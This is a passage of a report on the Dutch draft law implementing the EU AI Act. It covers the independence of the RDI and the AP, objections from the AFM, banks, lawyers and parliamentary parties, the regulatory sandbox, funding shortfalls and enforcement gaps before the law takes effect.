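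The general rule in Article 70 probably allows a ministerial inspectorate, because the AI Act reserves a stricter standard of independence for certain fields. The inspectorate must still be able to judge individual cases impartially. Article 70 could be read more strictly, since the EU Court of Justice held in *Commission v Germany* (2010) that independence normally means a public body can act without instructions or pressure. However, that case concerned data protection supervisors and a directive that demanded "complete independence".

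The RDI's position makes this harder to guarantee, because its ministry also promotes the digital economy. The ministry's Directie Digitale Economie guided the bill's preparation, and the state secretary for Digital Economy and Sovereignty is due to sign it. The same political leadership could therefore want a Dutch AI company to grow while its inspectorate considers recalling that company's product.

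The prime minister's 2015 instructions on state inspectorates, the *Aanwijzingen inzake de rijksinspecties*, offer some protection by barring ministers from stopping a specific investigation or steering its findings. These are internal government rules, not an act of parliament, so a cabinet could change them without new legislation. They also protect investigations more clearly than the decisions that follow, such as whether to impose a fine, which would formally be the minister's. The draft bill adds no limits on ministerial instructions to the RDI.

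The cabinet justified choosing the RDI mainly by citing its existing expertise and powers. In the cabinet letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat discussed independence in connection with the sensitive fields and wrote that the cabinet had taken the AI Act's conditions into account. It did not explain what would protect the RDI from the ministry's other interests.

For medical devices, Article 8.6 of the draft would designate the inspector general of the health inspectorate as the authority for supervision and the Health minister as the authority for enforcement. A similar provision for the RDI would give its inspector general a legal role that the minister responsible for the RDI could not withdraw, even if the minister kept the power to impose fines.

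### What the minister would control at the AP

The AP would hold its own powers, so the EZK minister could not decide its cases or instruct it on them. The draft would give the minister some general influence, as the comparison shows.

| Subject | RDI | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Formal holder of the powers | EZK minister | AP |
| Instructions in a single case | Possible under a mandate, within the 2015 rules | No such power in the draft |
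| General policy rules | Minister can set them for all the RDI's AI tasks | Minister can set them only on innovation and cooperation |
| Final decision on a fine | Minister, normally through an RDI official | AP, with the vote of the board member for AI |

The required vote of the board member for AI amounts to a veto, so colleagues who gave priority to data protection could not overrule the member. The member still could not decide alone. The member would also be the contact for the AP's staff on AI matters. The minister would not have the usual right to approve the board rules that set up this arrangement.

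The AP's existing advisory council would also advise on trustworthy AI, which in the draft includes protecting fundamental rights and supporting innovation.

Article 6.2 would also let the EZK minister specify what information the AP must provide about its AI work. The duty to consult and the exception for the sensitive fields would apply here as they do to the policy rules. Because policy rules are general, the minister could not use them to dictate the outcome of a particular investigation.

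The minister's policy rules could still affect the balance between the two coordinators. They could cover all of chapter 5, including Article 5.4, under which the minister and the AP are supposed to jointly coordinate supervision. The minister could thus set rules for how the AP carries out a shared task, while the AP would have no comparable power over the minister.

Article 3.2 also gives the EZK minister, probably by mistake, the sole right to appeal when a magistrate refuses permission to enter a home, even if the AP made the request. Article 3.4, on orders about websites and apps, gives the right to appeal to the market surveillance authority concerned. Using the same wording in Article 3.2 would let the AP bring its own appeals.

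## What have supervisors, interest groups and parliament objected to?

The public consultation on the April 2026 draft closed on 1 June. The Directoraat-generaal Economie en Digitalisering expected the Council of Ministers to discuss a revised bill around the summer and then send it to the Council of State for advice. In the cabinet letter, the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat said that submitting the bill to the House of Representatives depends on that advice and on full funding.

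As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have announced any of these steps. The Council of State could already be working on the bill, because its advice normally becomes public only when a bill goes to the House. Submission to the House seems further away. In mid-November, members of parliament noted that the government had not yet reserved money for the supervisors from 2028.

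The cabinet had asked all ten intended authorities to test whether the bill was workable. It also wanted advice from the AP on the legislation, from the regulatory burden board (ATR) on costs for companies, and from the Council for the Judiciary. The Tweede Kamer held a written consultation in June 2026, with questions to the state secretary from the social-liberal D66, the liberal VVD, the left-wing PRO, the Christian democratic CDA and the right-wing JA21. PRO asked when the cabinet would share the test results and whether the supervisors themselves agreed with the proposal. The state secretary does not appear to have published answers, so the government's position on most points is still the one in the April letter.

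### Ten authorities and one law

D66, the VVD, the CDA and JA21 asked how ten authorities would interpret the AI Act consistently. The VVD complained that the cabinet had mentioned efficiency and uniformity without discussing them in detail. D66 suggested joint enforcement frameworks, guidelines on interpretation and shared supervision agendas. PRO supported strong coordination but feared that supervisors would hesitate to act where their fields meet.

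JA21 asked how the RDI and the AP could enforce coordination, how supervisors would settle disputes, and which would lead when their powers overlap. It gave the example of an AI application that affects privacy, working conditions and health care.

In its letter, the cabinet relied on the RDI and the AP to coordinate, including by sharing good practice and conducting joint investigations. That does not answer JA21's question about enforcement, because neither of them could overrule another authority.

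There are good reasons not to give the RDI such a power. It would place a ministry above the AP, which would conflict with the AI Act's independence requirements in policing and migration. Extending the power to the procurator general would affect the independence of the courts. The bill could still include a procedure for disputes, such as a deadline after which one named authority takes the case.

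The CDA asked how companies and citizens would know which supervisor to approach. The cabinet answered that most organisations would keep the supervisor they already know, and that anyone with questions could turn to the RDI as the single point of contact. This helps a lift manufacturer more than a citizen with a complaint, who may not know what kind of AI system is involved.

Members of parliament have made similar complaints about digital policy in general. *Toenemend gemor in Kamer over gebrekkige digitale regie* (Reijner, 2026) describes a debate in which members across the House asked for more coordination, especially on cyber resilience. A passage about AI camera glasses illustrates the fragmentation. Under the April draft, such wireless glasses would concern at least two authorities, the RDI for the radio equipment and the AP for privacy and transparency.

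### The division of work in finance

The AFM supported much of the bill in its feasibility test of 11 June 2026 but objected to the division of powers between itself and DNB. Dutch financial supervision follows the "Twin Peaks" model, in which DNB checks whether institutions are financially sound and the AFM checks how they treat customers. The draft instead divides part of the AI supervision by type of firm. DNB would check a credit scoring model at a bank, while the AFM would check the same kind of model at a lender it licenses.

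The AFM alone would supervise transparency at all these firms, including about 340 banks, insurers and pension funds licensed by DNB. If a bank's chatbot failed to tell customers it was a machine, the AFM would deal with the breach, even if the cause lay in an AI system that DNB supervises. The two would therefore have to agree on when the AI Act applies and what counts as a violation. The AFM expects to need an extra cooperation protocol with DNB, and probably also with the AP, the RDI and the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights.

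The AFM wants the law to designate both supervisors for the prohibitions and the high-risk rules, each within its own role. It argues that the AI Act, like the AFM, protects individuals. Its proposal would restore the familiar division of roles, but two supervisors would then oversee the same credit model, which the cabinet had tried to avoid. The AFM also has its own interest in a wider mandate.

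The test is also relevant to the mismatch between the draft and the cabinet letter on the prohibitions. The AFM reads the draft as assigning it supervision of four prohibitions, instead of the two in the letter, and as making it responsible, together with DNB, for supervising certain forms of profiling, risk assessment and crime prediction. If that reading is right, the ministry may have intended a wider role for both supervisors, and DNB's inclusion in the article on prohibitions is less likely to be a drafting error.

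The banking association NVB was milder in its *Consultatiereactie* of 28 May 2026, which welcomed the structure as basically clear and recognisable. It mainly asked for a clearer division of tasks between DNB and the AFM, because banks cannot be sure who supervises them in a particular case until the minister adopts the planned regulation. It also asked whether the AFM's transparency task covers everything a financial institution does or only its financial services. A bank's chatbot for job applicants, for example, would fall under the AFM in the first case but probably not in the second.

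The NVB also questioned why the AP would supervise AI that banks use for recruitment and personnel management, when the AFM and DNB already know the sector. One explanation is that the AI Act assigns high-risk systems to financial supervisors only if their use is directly connected with providing financial services, and recruitment software normally is not.

Another concern was the number of roles the AP would have. It could approach a bank as privacy supervisor, market surveillance authority, coordinator or fundamental rights authority, and the bank might not know which. This matters because the AP has different powers in each role.

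The association also found too little in the proposal about cooperation with European bodies such as the AI Office and the European Central Bank. It asked how far a bank using a general-purpose model in a high-risk application could rely on the EU code of practice for such models. The AI Office oversees the model, but a Dutch authority would supervise the application.

### Confidential information and public warnings

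Supervisors must exchange information to cooperate, and some of it is sensitive. The NVB warned that details of the systems banks use to detect money laundering could help criminals avoid detection if they became public.

The AFM found the draft's general secrecy rules too weak for financial supervision, where stricter rules apply. It also wants to use what it learns under the AI Act in its other financial supervision and share it with supervisors abroad. The draft mainly provides for the reverse, the use of financial information for AI Act tasks.

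The AFM wants to be able to publish warnings, measures and penalties. The draft contains no rules on this, so the AFM concludes that it could not warn the public about a breach. Financial law lets it publish such decisions, and in its experience this makes supervision much more effective. The gap could also affect other authorities, unless the laws they already apply allow publication.

The bar association (NOvA) objected that the ministry had not consulted it about the supervision of lawyers. The draft implies that the AP would supervise lawyers' use of AI. But the local dean of the bar already supervises how lawyers serve their clients, and the NOvA considers the use of AI part of that service. Neither the bill nor the explanatory memorandum explains how the AP and the dean would coordinate.

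Data from an AI system in a law firm may include confidential information about clients. A lawyer can speak openly to the dean, who has the same duty of secrecy, but the AP does not have that duty. Dutch administrative law allows people with a professional duty of secrecy to refuse to cooperate with an inspector, so the AP might be unable to see what it needs.

The Dutch bar association (NOvA) asked for a safeguard for lawyers' professional secrecy, either in the law or in a policy document from the data protection authority (AP). It pointed to Luxembourg's draft law, which requires the supervisor to respect that secrecy, and to the Dutch consumer and market authority (ACM), which uses independent officers to protect privileged correspondence. It also asked the government to consider leaving AI supervision of lawyers entirely to the profession's own supervisors.

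A procedure like the ACM's could protect clients without exempting lawyers from the AP's supervision. The NOvA itself notes that a lawyer's use of an AI system does not automatically make the system high-risk, so the problem also looks limited for now.

### One sandbox for every sector

The cabinet plans a single regulatory sandbox for all sectors. The VVD doubted that one test environment could serve both online companies and companies testing on land, on water and in the air. It asked why the cabinet did not want several, whether the first would be ready by August 2026, and whether the law would allow the whole country to become a sandbox.

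The last idea would be hard to reconcile with the AI Act, which requires each participant to agree on a specific plan with an authority and test for a limited time. D66 was more concerned with access for start-ups and research institutions that have few lawyers. JA21 asked how supervisors would keep experiments from harming fundamental rights or safety.

The sandbox would also add to the supervisors' workload. The AFM could not estimate how many financial firms would apply. It noted that approving test plans in advance would be a new task for it, although a more central supervisor might still take that on.

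### Who will pay for supervision?

In their final advice of November 2024, the RDI and the AP asked for money to prepare while the government was still writing the bill, because the AI Act's deadlines were fixed. The 3.1 million euros for 2024 mentioned in the exchange between Rajkowski and Beljaarts was for setting up supervision. The April letter contained no estimate of how much money the RDI or any other authority would need to carry out that supervision.

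PRO worried about the cabinet's suggestion that supervisors might have to shift priorities within existing budgets. It expected the new tasks to raise costs, possibly considerably. It pointed out that the AP had repeatedly asked for more money for its existing work, and feared that the AP would have to choose between tasks. The CDA warned against giving supervisors legal duties that they lacked the money or specialists to perform. D66 asked whether the authorities had enough technical expertise, and JA21 noted that AI specialists are scarce on the labour market.

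PRO also asked what the cabinet meant by "full" funding and whether it would make all the necessary extra money available. If money moved from other tasks counts as funding, the cabinet could meet the funding condition without increasing the RDI's budget.

The AFM's test shows how uncertain the costs are, even for a supervisor that has studied them. Its budget framework for 2025–2028 includes four full-time positions for the AI Act. The AFM now considers that an underestimate, but it has not given a new number. It would have to supervise these firms:

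| Firms under the AFM's AI supervision | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Financial advisers and intermediaries | 6,300 |
| Investment firms and funds | 190 |
| Consumer credit providers | 85 |
| Mortgage lenders | 60 |
| Banks, insurers and pension funds licensed by DNB | 340 |

With four positions, each employee would be responsible for more than 1,700 firms. The workload would depend on how many of these firms use AI that the Act covers, which the AFM did not yet know. The AFM also expected providers of short-term credit to join the list in November 2026. It could not yet estimate the IT costs of a reporting point for serious incidents.

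The AFM still called the bill workable, on conditions that included cooperation agreements, clearer secrecy and publication rules, and a review of the costs in the third quarter of 2027. It expects to absorb the extra staff within its current framework, which financial firms help to pay for through levies. The NVB questioned whether the benefits of sectoral supervision outweigh a possible rise in those levies. The AFM also cannot fully plan its workload until the RDI and the AP have worked out the sandbox and the cooperation between supervisors.

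Members El Boujdaini, Zwinkels and Kathmann took up the funding question in the debate on the ministry's 2027 budget. The Tweede Kamer's *Gewijzigde motie van het lid El Boujdaini c.s.* (2026), dated 17 November, states that the AI Act requires member states to give their supervisors sufficient resources, and that the government has not yet reserved money for 2028 onwards to equip the authorities for supervision and for monitoring AI's effects on fundamental rights. The motion asks the government to assess what supervision requires and to inform the House before the 2027 spring budget memorandum.

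The published motion does not include the minister's verdict or a vote. Even if the House adopts it, the House would only be requesting an inventory, not providing money. The first full year of the rules for Annex III systems is 2028, so the funding gap falls in the period when the RDI's work on critical infrastructure would begin in earnest.

The wider budget appears tight. Reijner (2026), in *Frustraties in de Commissie Digitale Zaken*, reported that no extra money was available for the plans a House committee discussed on 30 September, and that the cabinet seemed to have given state secretaries Aerdts and Van der Burg little leeway. That debate concerned digital government, but Aerdts is also responsible for the implementation bill.

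### What happens while there is no law?

The cabinet wrote that it had "accepted the consequence" of a late law so it could design the supervision carefully. PRO asked what that meant and called the late implementation of digital legislation a pattern. D66 and the CDA asked how the cabinet would give organisations clarity in the meantime. In its letter, the cabinet said only that companies must comply with the AI Act regardless.

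The prohibitions and most transparency duties already apply. *Wat je moet weten van de AI Act en de nieuwe transparantie-eisen* (Monterie, 2026) reports that the European Commission began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026. But the Commission cannot replace the missing Dutch supervisors, because it supervises only general-purpose models and certain AI systems.

JA21 asked which powers the supervisors could use in the meantime. They have none under the AI Act yet. The cabinet confirmed that they will receive their formal task and powers only when the implementation law takes effect. The AFM likewise wrote that, until the law designates it, it cannot supervise even the rules that already apply.

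Older laws cover some cases. For example, the ACM can act against a company that uses algorithms to mislead consumers. But these laws give no supervisor an obvious basis for fining a company only because it failed to mark AI-generated images as the AI Act requires.

PRO cited Meta's scraping of facial images as an example of a banned practice that continues, and asked who could intervene. However, the AI Act bans untargeted scraping to build or expand facial recognition databases, which does not necessarily cover collecting photos to train a chatbot. Privacy law may still restrict that collection.

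Minister Beljaarts considered retroactive enforcement possible, but it would be easier for orders than for fines. Dutch administrative law allows a sanction only if a legal provision described both the violation and the sanction before the conduct took place. A company could therefore contest a fine for something it did before the Dutch law existed. An authority could more safely order the company to end a violation that continued after the law took effect.

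The delay has had little effect on the RDI so far, because the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure apply only from 2 December 2027. But if the cabinet waits until the spring budget memorandum to submit the bill, both houses of parliament may have only about six months to pass it before that date.

JA21 also raised the problem that companies have had to plan around changing dates. When the consultation opened, Security Management's *EU AI Act Nederlandse toezichthouders AP en RDI krijgen sleutelrol* told organisations to expect full application around August 2026, including the cybersecurity requirements for high-risk systems. The AI omnibus then postponed those requirements. The NVB asked how the minister would work the omnibus into the Dutch bill and the supervision structure.

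The VVD asked whether the Commission could start an infringement procedure and whether other member states were also late. The cabinet did not discuss the risk of a procedure in its letter, but the risk exists because the deadline for designating authorities passed on 2 August 2025. The Commission would first send a formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and could then take the Netherlands to the EU Court of Justice.

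A fine would take longer because the AI Act is a regulation, so the Commission would have to win one case and then bring another if the Netherlands still did not comply. With a directive, the Court can impose a penalty in its first judgment if a member state fails to report how it has implemented the law. The Commission may also be less inclined to single out the Netherlands because other member states are late too.
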